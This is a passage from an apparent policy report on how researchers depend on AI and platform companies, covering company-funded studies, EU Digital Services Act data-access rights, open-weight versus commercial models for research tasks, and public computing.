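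The remedy depends on whether grants change researchers' views or companies fund researchers who already agree with them. If grants change views, a contract that guarantees the researcher's freedom to publish should help. The same contract would not help if companies select researchers who already agree, because those researchers would have published the same conclusions anyway. To prevent that selection, someone other than the company has to choose who gets the money.

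One could try to separate the two effects by following the same researchers before and after they receive funding, but this isn't conclusive, since people sometimes seek company money because their interests have already changed. Random allocation would be much better, and OpenAI may have created it unintentionally. It planned to draw its first 10,000 seats by lottery from applications covering up to 65,000 people, so winners and losers should have been similar at the start. If independent researchers had the list, they could check whether the winners later chose different topics, wrote more favorably about OpenAI or switched to its products.

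The comparison would have limits. It would measure the effect of free software, which is probably weaker than that of a grant that pays someone's salary. Most applicants work in fields where they have little occasion to criticise OpenAI. Applicants who lost could apply again in November, when grants went to whoever applied first, so the two groups differed cleanly for only a few months.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election studies

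The most ambitious attempt to protect academics' independence inside a company project began before the 2020 US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of 17 outside academics, who worked with researchers at Meta (then called Facebook). Meta changed what tens of thousands of consenting users saw, and the team measured the effect on their political attitudes.

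Academics who work with a company's data have to rely on the company to describe it accurately. Facebook had given academics a large dataset through a separate programme called Social Science One. In 2021, after the election team had set its rules, the company admitted that this dataset left out about half of its US users. Fabio Giglietto discovered the error by comparing the data with figures Facebook had published elsewhere. Several teams had already spent months on the faulty data.

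The election team had several safeguards. The academics took no pay from Meta, although the company covered data collection costs. They registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, so nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome result. The lead academics had the final say over the papers' content, and Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. But only Meta's employees could work with the raw user data.

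The first four papers appeared in July 2023. In one experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some users from Facebook's usual algorithm-ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent less time on Facebook and saw about two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Another experiment cut what users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on polarisation. A third paper used data on 208 million users and found that conservatives and liberals saw very different political news.

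Meta presented the results as further evidence that its platforms don't by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Stroud said the papers didn't support all of the company's statements. The experiments lasted three months, a short time to change political views people have held for years, and they couldn't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once.

Michael Wagner, a political communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but didn't recommend the arrangement as a model for future work. The academics were independent only because Meta allowed it. They also depended on Meta's staff to know what data existed and how its systems worked, so they could easily miss questions an insider would have thought to ask.

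A dispute in 2024 illustrated his concern. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced views of misinformation by about a quarter and affected the users who had kept the usual feed. Readers might therefore have concluded that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation better than it does. Guess and colleagues stood by their results. They had compared the two feeds as they operated during the study, and had warned that the effects might differ at other times.

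Both sides are partly right. If the emergency changes had been in force for the whole experiment, correcting for them would reduce the extra untrustworthy content in the newest-first feed from about two-thirds to about a quarter. The changes covered only part of the experiment, so the newest-first feed probably did show more untrustworthy content, although the two teams measured misinformation differently. The results on polarisation are harder to adjust, because nobody can rerun the 2020 election with the normal algorithm.

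Later experiments did not need a platform's permission. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, paid X users to switch feeds for seven weeks, which anyone can do in the settings. Turning the algorithm off had little effect on political views, much as in the Facebook experiment. But turning it on made people's views more conservative, partly because they began following accounts that they kept following afterwards. The Facebook experiment only turned the algorithm off, so it could not have detected this effect.

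AI companies have started to use arrangements like Meta's. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of how people use Claude and Anthropic collected the data for them.

### The case for accepting company support

Researchers who accept company support can argue that the alternative is often no study. At the time, no university could have changed the Facebook feeds of tens of thousands of people without Meta's help, and researchers learned a good deal from the papers despite their limits. Public money is also scarcer. Ahmed and colleagues put US government spending on AI outside defence at $1.5 billion in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Public computing centres can fill some of the gap, but a small college may not have the staff to use them.

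The argument is strongest for poorer institutions. A wealthy department can buy ChatGPT accounts for everyone, while a lecturer elsewhere might have to pay from her own salary. The University of California made a similar case for its OpenAI contract, arguing that students' access currently depends on whether they can afford it. Lincoln and Kenney reject this reasoning for California State because they don't think a product that gives unsupported answers is worth distributing equally. Their objection applies more to teaching than to research, since trained scientists are better placed than students to notice a bad answer.

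The largest programme began with universities that tend to be richer and need it less, because OpenAI opened its July round only to those with a high level of research activity. OpenAI says it is particularly interested in people with limited resources for its Researcher Access Program, but offers them at most $1,000. A 12-month subscription is also too short for a four-year doctorate, especially if the student's university can't pay when it ends.

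Refusing all company support would mostly hurt researchers who have no other source of money. Better terms would help them more, starting with support that lasts as long as the project and is open to people who study the company itself. It would also help if someone outside the company chose the recipients. In October, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) announced partnerships with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups. If those partners decide who gets the credits, critics of Anthropic might have a fairer chance at them.

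## Legal rights to data: what Europe's law has delivered so far

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest online services, so access no longer depends entirely on a company's goodwill. The law entered into force in November 2022, less than three months before Twitter announced the end of free access to its API. Researchers have since used it to get public posts from several platforms, with very uneven success. But as of mid-September 2026, regulators had apparently not approved any requests for the internal data that the law also covers.

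### Two routes to data

Article 40 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which services it covers. Researchers may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public health, children and mental well-being (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

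| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts, comments, numbers of likes | Moderation records, tests of new features |
| Who can apply | Academics, non-profit groups and independent researchers | Researchers at a university or other research organisation |
| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the company's EU home country |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the regulator's decision |

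Researchers who want public data apply directly to the company, which might offer them an API or a searchable library of posts, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask for no more than their study needs. The company must supply data in real time where technically possible.

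Requests for non-public data go through national regulators, in several steps:

1. The researcher applies through an EU website, either to the regulator in her own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. The second regulator always makes the final decision, and for most large platforms that is Ireland's.
2. If the regulator approves, it makes her a "vetted researcher" for that project and sends the company a "reasoned request", which says what data to provide, how and by when.
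3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request.
4. The regulator has 15 days to rule on the company's objection. If they still disagree, they can try mediation.

If both sides used all the time allowed, these steps would take about 142 days, or nearly five months. Mediation and the time the company gets to deliver the data would add to that.

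The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, created much of this procedure, including the shared website, the 80-day limit and the mediation stage. It also requires companies to publish catalogues of the data they hold, since researchers can't easily request data they don't know about. So far the catalogues are superficial, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Researchers therefore have to guess what data a platform records about, for example, how it profiles users or flags suspicious posts.

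The rules also never define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that this lets companies limit the term to ready-made sets of anonymous totals. A platform might tell a researcher who wants to read its instructions to moderators that these aren't data.

### Requests for internal data

Regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the website opened (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Most concerned social media, and the topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official said the next day that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Weller said in September that regulators had still not approved any application.

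One report conflicts with Weller's account. Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes the group as making a request, so Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken an application for access. If Weller was right, nobody could yet have published a study based on vetted access.

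*If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how a request for TikTok data on Romania's 2024 presidential election was refused. Researchers from two Dutch universities, two computer scientists and a lawyer, were studying whether hidden payments to influencers had helped some candidates. They asked for posts that TikTok's research API failed to return, and for internal material such as reported content and the guidelines for removing it.

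The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the website opened, and the Irish regulator refused the application 114 days later, on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of the seven criteria. Among other things, the researchers had not shown that they could keep the data secure or explained well enough why they needed data from the period they chose. They also failed to prove that they worked at a university, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator.

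These applicants were unusually well prepared. Two of them had taken part in a pilot project on how the procedure should work, and they had used the same kind of data management plan in successful grant applications. They concluded that an Article 40 request is a legal procedure that needs the university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. They also admitted that they had applied too early, before the Irish regulator published its guidance in February 2026. Later applicants should do better, but small universities may lack the staff to help them.

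According to Weller, researchers also need a formal assessment of the risks to people's privacy and must meet international security standards. They have to apply separately for each platform, so a team comparing how a rumour spread on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube would need three approvals and could not finish the comparison until the last one arrived.

### Requests for public data

Researchers have had more success with public data. Slashdot's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* reports that the DSA40 Collaboratory, a German project that tracks applications for data, had recorded 46 applications, of which companies approved 20 and rejected 14. These were probably requests for public data, because regulators had approved none for non-public data. TikTok approved 11 of the 13 applications it received, while the other companies approved only 9 of 33.

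Researchers report their applications to the tracker voluntarily, and its coordinator, L. K. Seiling, thinks the true rejection rate is higher than the tracker shows. X's record supports this view. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that the European Commission found X had accepted just 4.7% of the requests it received.

Platforms have also added their own conditions. Tech Policy Press' *Researcher Access to Platform Data and the DSA* reports that Google admitted only researchers based in the EU, although the law sets no such limit. In the survey by Mimizuka and colleagues, most applicants were still waiting or had been turned down. Some researchers had never applied because they didn't know the programmes existed.

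Approved access doesn't guarantee good data. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) tested what the official research tools provide. Tech Policy Press' *What X’s Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* describes such a test. Researchers set up artificial accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections and saved every post the platforms showed those accounts. They then searched for the same posts in Meta's Content Library and TikTok's research API.

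The tools left out whole categories of posts, removed details from others and restricted how researchers could work with the data. TikTok's high approval rate is therefore less impressive than it looks, since Goanta and Iamnitchi turned to the regulator partly because TikTok's API was incomplete. Audits like this one, which examine the public route itself, are among the first studies to come out of it.

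### Fines and court cases

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the law. X had failed to give researchers the access the law requires, and it was also fined for misleading blue ticks on accounts and a poor archive of advertisements.

Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* reports that X had steered rejected applicants towards its paid API. In its decision, the Commission found that such costs unlawfully restrict research when there is no proper alternative. It also found that X could not reject applicants for lacking a university post or exclude researchers from outside the EU. The Commission objected to X's ban on scraping by eligible researchers, but the terms X introduced six weeks after the decision still prohibited scraping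 without written consent.

X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, which may take years to rule. The adult site Stripchat brought a case over its designation in 2024, and that case ended only in October 2026. While X's case is pending, the company has had to propose improvements, and by July 2026 researchers were examining its corrective measures.

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, as Slaughter and May's *TikTok and Meta found to have breached DSA* reports. A company can answer such findings, or avoid a fine by making binding promises, as AliExpress has done. When the Commission summarised its enforcement of public data access in May 2026, the only fine it mentioned was X's.

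Researchers can also go to court themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, sued X for data on online debate around a German election, but lost because it had waited too long. German courts expect anyone seeking an urgent order to act within a month or two of learning about the problem, which is hard for researchers who have spent months emailing a platform in the hope of avoiding a lawsuit.

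The group won a later case in Berlin over data on Hungary's 2026 election. The precedent is useful because a court can act before an election, while a Commission investigation takes years. But it may not work everywhere because, as Peers notes, the EU's own courts haven't yet decided whether individuals can enforce the DSA against the largest platforms.

### Reddit and ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, the gaming platform Roblox and ChatGPT to its list under the Digital Services Act. They have until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

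Reddit plans to close its public API in March 2027, but from January it will have to give eligible researchers access to public posts. If the Commission applies the same reasoning as it did to X, Reddit won't be able to make them all buy a licence. A team studying health misinformation among European users should qualify for access, but a linguist studying how slang changes probably won't, because that work doesn't concern systemic risks.

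Schumacher (2026) reports in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot on the list. The Commission classed it as a search engine because it can search the web, and its search function alone has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. Tobias Mast, a media lawyer at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, considers this defensible. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026), he predicts that other chatbots with search functions will be listed once they have enough users. Some AI products, such as AI Overviews in Google Search, are already covered because they belong to a listed service.

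It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that it covers the part that retrieves information, not the part that holds conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. The Commission had not published its full decision when Mast commented on it in early September.

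Vetted researchers studying which news sites ChatGPT relies on when Europeans ask about an election could request records of how often it cited each site and how many users clicked through. This request fits the search function well. A team studying whether long conversations encourage delusions, as Kirgis and colleagues did, would find it harder to get data. Harm to mental well-being is a listed systemic risk, but most of these conversations may involve no web search, so OpenAI could argue that they fall outside the designation.

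The public route may offer less, because a chatbot's answers normally appear only to the person who asked. Researchers might argue that they should be allowed to send questions to ChatGPT automatically and record the answers, which OpenAI's terms prohibit. The Commission's objection to X's scraping ban gives that argument some support, but nobody has tested whether an answer that doesn't exist until someone asks for it counts as "publicly accessible".

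Even a generous reading of Article 40 would not reduce most of researchers' dependence on AI companies. It gives them data about a service, but not model weights, cheaper API access or a right to keep using a model version after its retirement, so a sociologist who labels newspaper articles with GPT-5 gains nothing from it. A request could also take 142 days before mediation, more than a quarter of the 491 days that GPT-5 was available.

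### What outsiders know about chatbot use

For now, most of what outsiders know about how people use chatbots comes from the companies. For a 2025 study of consumer ChatGPT use, OpenAI had software sort about 1.5 million conversations by topic so that no person needed to read them. Anthropic uses a similar method for its Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people do with Claude, and publishes some of the totals.

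These studies use far more conversations than an outside team could collect, and the automated sorting protects users. But outsiders can't check whether the software put a conversation in the right category, which matters most for sensitive topics. If a classifier misses half of the conversations in which someone talks about suicide, the published total will be half the true number.

The best-known open alternative is WildChat, which Wenting Zhao and colleagues released in 2024. They gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website if they agreed to let the researchers record and share their conversations. The first full release contained about a million conversations. Anyone can read them, re-sort them and challenge others' conclusions, which is impossible with the companies' figures.

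However, WildChat's users weren't typical. The website was on Hugging Face, which is popular with programmers, and it didn't require an account, which may have attracted people who didn't want their prompts linked to their names. The original collection also covers models that OpenAI has since retired. It is still a good source of real prompts, but it doesn't reliably show how often the general public asks for any particular thing.

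Users can also download their own ChatGPT histories and donate them to researchers. This doesn't require approval from the company or a regulator, and researchers can ask the donors about their health, work or politics. However, people with embarrassing histories are less likely to volunteer. Vetted access could in principle avoid this bias by giving researchers a random sample to analyse under secure conditions, if the law turns out to cover the chat function.

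### The United States and Britain

The United States has no equivalent law. Senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2021 and again in 2023, but Congress has not passed it. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation, a government research funder, would have reviewed research proposals, and platforms would have had to supply data for those it approved. The bill would also have shielded researchers and journalists from legal liability for collecting public data themselves, as long as they protected people's privacy.

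American researchers can use the European law, but only to study risks in Europe. A team in Texas could therefore have a stronger legal claim to posts about an election in Hungary than to posts about one in Texas.

A 2025 law lets British ministers create a system for researchers to access data, but Boutopoulou argues in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026) that researchers still lack the data they need. She gives the example of new protections for teenagers that Meta agreed to in a US settlement in August 2026, subject to court approval. The British government expects similar protections for British users, but without data, outsiders will find it hard to check whether they work.

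### Privacy, trade secrets and state control

Platforms opposed Article 40, arguing that their data are sensitive and that academics might handle them carelessly. Weller pointed out that the same companies sell data to customers. The Cambridge Analytica scandal shows that the worry has some basis, but it is a much better argument for protecting private messages than public posts. Democracy Reporting International (2025) notes that YouTube lets approved researchers scrape public data, which suggests that rules for researchers can replace the locked online environment that Meta requires.

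Internal data need stronger protection, which makes research based on them harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect that vetted researchers won't be able to share their data with anyone outside the team, including peer reviewers. Other scientists would then have to trust the analysis or go through the full application process themselves. Privacy can also be a reason to grant access. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) warns about what recommendation systems infer from personal data, and researchers can hardly study those inferences without access to platforms' internal data.

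A company can cite trade secrets to ask for changes to a data request, but not to refuse it outright. If OpenAI didn't want to reveal how ChatGPT ranks sources, it would have to suggest an alternative, such as letting researchers run their analysis on OpenAI's machines and take away only the results. That might be a reasonable compromise, but the researchers would have to trust OpenAI's description of the data, as the academics in the 2020 election studies had to trust Meta's.

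The restriction to European risks is harder to defend scientifically, though European lawmakers' reasons for it are easy to see. Brazilian researchers can apply, but not to study a Brazilian election. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) describes slow and complex vetting as a further obstacle in its discussion of the "Global Majority" (Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the wealthy West). The restriction may also distort research within Europe. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) reports an observation by Seiling and a colleague, Sophia Graf, that application forms shape what researchers say they will study.

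The vetted route lets a state body decide who counts as a researcher. Someone studying whether governments press platforms to delete lawful posts would need a government-appointed regulator to approve the project. The seven criteria limit the regulator's freedom to reject work it dislikes, and applicants can challenge a refusal in court, although for most platforms that means a case under Irish law. So far, there is no sign that regulators have refused anyone for political reasons. The more immediate problem is that one national authority has to examine requests for most of the world's largest platforms.

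Leaving the decision to companies is also risky, given X's 4.7% acceptance rate. A panel of academics could assess whether a project is sound and its researchers independent, leaving the regulator to check only the legal and security conditions. That would shorten the queue in Dublin and make it harder for a government or company to keep out its critics.

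## Open models and public computing: how well they replace commercial access

The Digital Services Act gives researchers data, but to have a model they can keep, they need open weights and a computer to run them on. Open models now come close to commercial ones at labelling text and extracting facts from medical reports, and a small model trained for a single task often outperforms both. However, researchers who want to know how ChatGPT responds to its users still have to study ChatGPT itself, and most open models also come from companies.

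### Labelling text

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* compared 19 language models on 18 labelling tasks, using 7,977 texts. The models received written instructions but no labelled examples. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give every category equal weight, so a model can't do well by ignoring the rare ones.

The best closed model beat the best open-weight model on every task, but the median gap was only about four points. The gap was under two points on six tasks, including detecting misinformation and judging politeness, and over ten on five, including recognising emotions and veiled hate speech. The comparison included 11 closed models and 8 open ones, which gave closed models more chances of a top score. Open models on rented servers cost $0.04 to $0.50 per 1,000 texts, compared with $0.12 to $7.90 for closed models.

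RoBERTa-large, an open model from 2019, did surprisingly well. It is tiny by current standards, but an earlier team had fine-tuned it on labelled examples of each task. Its 2023 scores, available for 17 tasks, beat those of every 2026 language model on 9 of them. It scored 71.6 at rating empathy in conversations, while the best new model scored 31.4. Fine-tuning may have partly taught it the habits of the people who labelled the test, but a researcher with her own coding rules usually wants a model to learn how she labels.

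A gap of a few points between open and commercial models need not distort a study's conclusions. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (Karjus, 2026) describes methods that use a random sample of expert labels to correct estimates based on a model's labels. With this correction, a slightly weaker model mainly makes the estimate less precise, which researchers can offset by labelling more texts by hand.

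### Medical reports

Hospitals have an extra reason to prefer open models, because patients' records never have to leave the building. In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open-weight models and four versions of GPT-4 on 2,923 reports of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. The best of each kind, Falcon3-10b and GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.98 out of 1. The open models ran on one workstation with a 48-gigabyte graphics card. The reports followed a template, which made the task easier than most.

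In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) used less orderly material, asking ten yes-or-no questions about each of 100 notes from a lung clinic. Three specialists answered 96.2% of the questions correctly. Seven of the 12 models matched them, including both sizes of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI that the team ran on its own machine. The closed models had a slight disadvantage because the team tested them in early 2025 and gpt-oss after its release that August.

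Local models do worse when a question requires judgement. Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues (2026), in *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, tested five of them on 300 German cancer reports. The best was 97.6% accurate at identifying where a cancer had spread, against 98.4% for people. It was 78.3% accurate on whether the treatment was working, against 86.0% for people. People also found this second question hard, with two human coders agreeing only 76% of the time. The study included no closed model, so it doesn't show whether paying for one would have helped.

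Very small models also perform poorly without extra training for the task. A review, *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, cites a test on breast cancer reports in which GPT-4o was 96.1% accurate and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, was 75.0% accurate. But *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models* found that, after fine-tuning, the same Llama model extracted every item correctly from 90% of reports on average. It did about as well as a second human annotator and needed only desktop-grade hardware.

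### Coding and harder tasks

The best open models nearly match closed ones at some kinds of programming. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with closed models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On FrontierSWE, a test of real software repairs, Kimi K3 scored 81.2 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.6. Most of these results come from the models' developers.

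The gap is wider on some other tasks. Mozilla reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time at finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, compared with 41% for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. A historian searching a large archive would notice that difference. Open models are also six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

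The delay is shorter for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched what a closed model had achieved 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Three months seldom matters in academic work, which is slow enough that a paper appearing this winter probably used a closed model weaker than the open ones now available.

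Size is often the bigger obstacle. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October, has 816 billion parameters and needs 816 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, 17 times what Fink's workstation card holds. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader on a general index, and the best that fits on a single graphics card scored 23 points below the leader.

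### What it costs to label 170,000 events

Meher tried commercial and local models on the same terrorism database, so his figures can be compared directly. The table covers the task of sorting 170,623 events into nine types of attack.

| | Commercial API | Small local model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Writing and testing a prompt | $5–15 of rented computing, about four hours, and labelled examples |
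| Cost of one pass | $17–85 | Almost nothing |
| Cost of a whole project | $85–1,700 | $5–15 plus the labelling |
| Time for one pass | About 22 hours | About 25 minutes on a MacBook |
| Accuracy on 2,000 test events | 56–66% | 76% |
| Rerun in five years | Only if someone still serves that version | Yes, with a saved 700 MB file |

The times for a full pass are projections from smaller runs. An API user could finish sooner by sending more requests at once, if the provider's rate limit allowed it.

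The local model's price excludes labeling the training data, which may be the largest expense. Meher used events that people had already classified over many years. A researcher without labeled data might label 5,000 events by hand. At one minute each and $20 an hour, that would cost about $1,670, close to the top of the API range. Only about 18 of those events would be hijackings, whereas Meher's model had 613 to learn from and still found only 40 of the 154 in his test data.

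Skipping the training here would save effort but lose too much accuracy. Three local models that Meher used without fine-tuning were right only 31% to 52% of the time, worse than every commercial service he tried. The small model's advantage came from the labelled examples, and it is cheap to run because it is small. The researcher can keep it because it is open.

For a one-off project without labelled data, the API is still the sensible choice, provided the researcher checks a sample of the results. The local model makes more sense for a researcher who already has labelled data or plans to add new events every year. A project with only a few hundred texts may need neither, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that labelling a small collection by hand can be cheaper and more efficient.

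### Studying the products people use

In *The benefits of open-source AI*, Blankvoort (2026) recommends strictly open models wherever possible and sees only a limited role for research on closed ones. This is good advice for choosing a labelling tool, but Blankvoort undervalues research on AI's effects. Finding that Llama does not encourage delusions, for example, would not show that ChatGPT doesn't.

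Running ChatGPT's model from its weights would not show researchers what ordinary users see, because the product also includes a system prompt, filters and whatever the company stores about each user. To study that, researchers need access to the product itself, whether through permission in the company's terms, a safe harbour or a legal right.

Open models are better for finding out why a model behaves as it does. Researchers can examine an open model's internal calculations, or retrain it with some of the data removed and see what changes. A lab could trace flattery to a particular kind of training in an open model, then check whether ChatGPT flatters people in the same situations. Blankvoort also argues, fairly, that a study of one commercial model reveals little about AI in general.

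### Open weights come from companies too

Researchers who stop using a company's API often switch to a local model from the same company. The most accurate local model in Passweg's study was OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the other four came from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. A hospital can keep a model it has already downloaded, but it is not entitled to the next version.

Meta shows how quickly a company's policy can change. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on one consumer graphics card. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and share it (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). In September Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 15 October it published *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to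 Date* (2026). *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes this as a conditional change of policy. Meta seems to decide model by model, so labs have to read each licence before building on a new release.

Chinese developers lead in open models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open models would outrank the best Western one. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

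The Chinese government may soon have more control over future model releases. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for new open-source exports. Models that researchers have already downloaded should therefore be unaffected, but later ones might be delayed or never released abroad. The draft doesn't cover API access, so a foreign lab might still be able to pay to use a model that it could no longer download.

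Prices can rise for open models as well. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August. Customers of a closed provider would have to pay the increase or change models, but DeepSeek's customers can look for another host of the same model, or run it themselves if they have enough hardware.

### Public computing

Governments could supply that hardware, and several have started to. In January 2023 a US federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics computing power, data and models. The National Science Foundation opened a much smaller pilot a year later. It combined government supercomputers with company donations, so researchers still depended on companies, although that dependence was spread across more of them. The donations included $30 million in support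 from Nvidia, $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft and up to $1 million in credits from OpenAI for research on subjects such as AI safety.

The public programme's first round, in May 2024, supported 35 projects, and the total reached several hundred during 2025. OpenAI's offer of free ChatGPT accounts drew over 13,000 applications in less than two weeks. A chatbot account is very different from time on a supercomputer, but judging by these numbers, many academics seem to want help that the public programme is too small to give.

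California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that set up a group to design a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. The group must report by 1 January 2027, and under the law the project can go ahead only if the state budget funds it. Researchers cannot plan studies around the cluster until the state has paid for it and built it.

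Europe already has large supercomputers such as JUPITER, a €500 million machine that opened in Jülich, Germany, in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. If 1,000 university labs each used eight of those chips all year, they would take up about a third of the machine. Climate scientists, physicists and engineers need it as well, and Europe's "AI factories" programme also gives start-ups time on public supercomputers. Supercomputers usually run jobs from a queue, which suits producing a batch of 170,000 labels much better than running a live experiment with volunteers.

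### OLMo and Apertus

Public money also pays for fully open models. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Researchers need that information to rule out contamination, which happens when test material is in a model's training data. A model trained on the terrorism database, for example, might reproduce the right label for an attack from that data and get a misleadingly high score.

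Two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, along with its weights, training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and took about 6 million chip-hours to train, equivalent to using the whole JUPITER supercomputer for ten days. A public body can therefore train a model like this occasionally, but probably not every few months as companies do.

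AI2's OLMo 3 followed in November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Three months earlier, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia had promised AI2 $152 million to build open models for science, with about half coming from Nvidia. So even the best-known fully open project in the United States relies partly on a company that sells chips to nearly every AI developer.

Fully open models are still weaker than commercial and open-weight models. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) found this gap and recommended giving openness more weight when the difference in quality is small. A fine-tuned fully open model may be good enough for routine labelling, but is less likely to be adequate for help with difficult code.

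### Cheaper remedies

Researchers, universities and providers could reduce the harm without building anything on this scale.

| Remedy | Who must act | Lever it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the exact model version | Authors, journals, university IT departments | Silent changes, by making some of them visible |
| Repeating the analysis on an open-weight model | Authors and reviewers | Retirement and price rises |
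| Archiving prompts and outputs | Authors and data archives | Retirement, in part |
| Longer notice | Providers | Retirement during a study |
| Access to retired models | Providers | Retirement |
| Preserving weights | Providers | None until someone can run them |
| Exit terms in contracts | Universities | Prices, rate limits and account bans |

Reporting a model's version takes almost no effort, but researchers can't always do it. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o through their hospital's gateway, which identified the model by an alias and didn't show which dated version produced each response. They could give the exact version of gpt-oss because they had downloaded it. Universities that run such gateways should include the version with every response. Journals could also require researchers to report it. Siddiq and colleagues propose a graded scale of reproducibility to replace the usual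 all-or-nothing badge.

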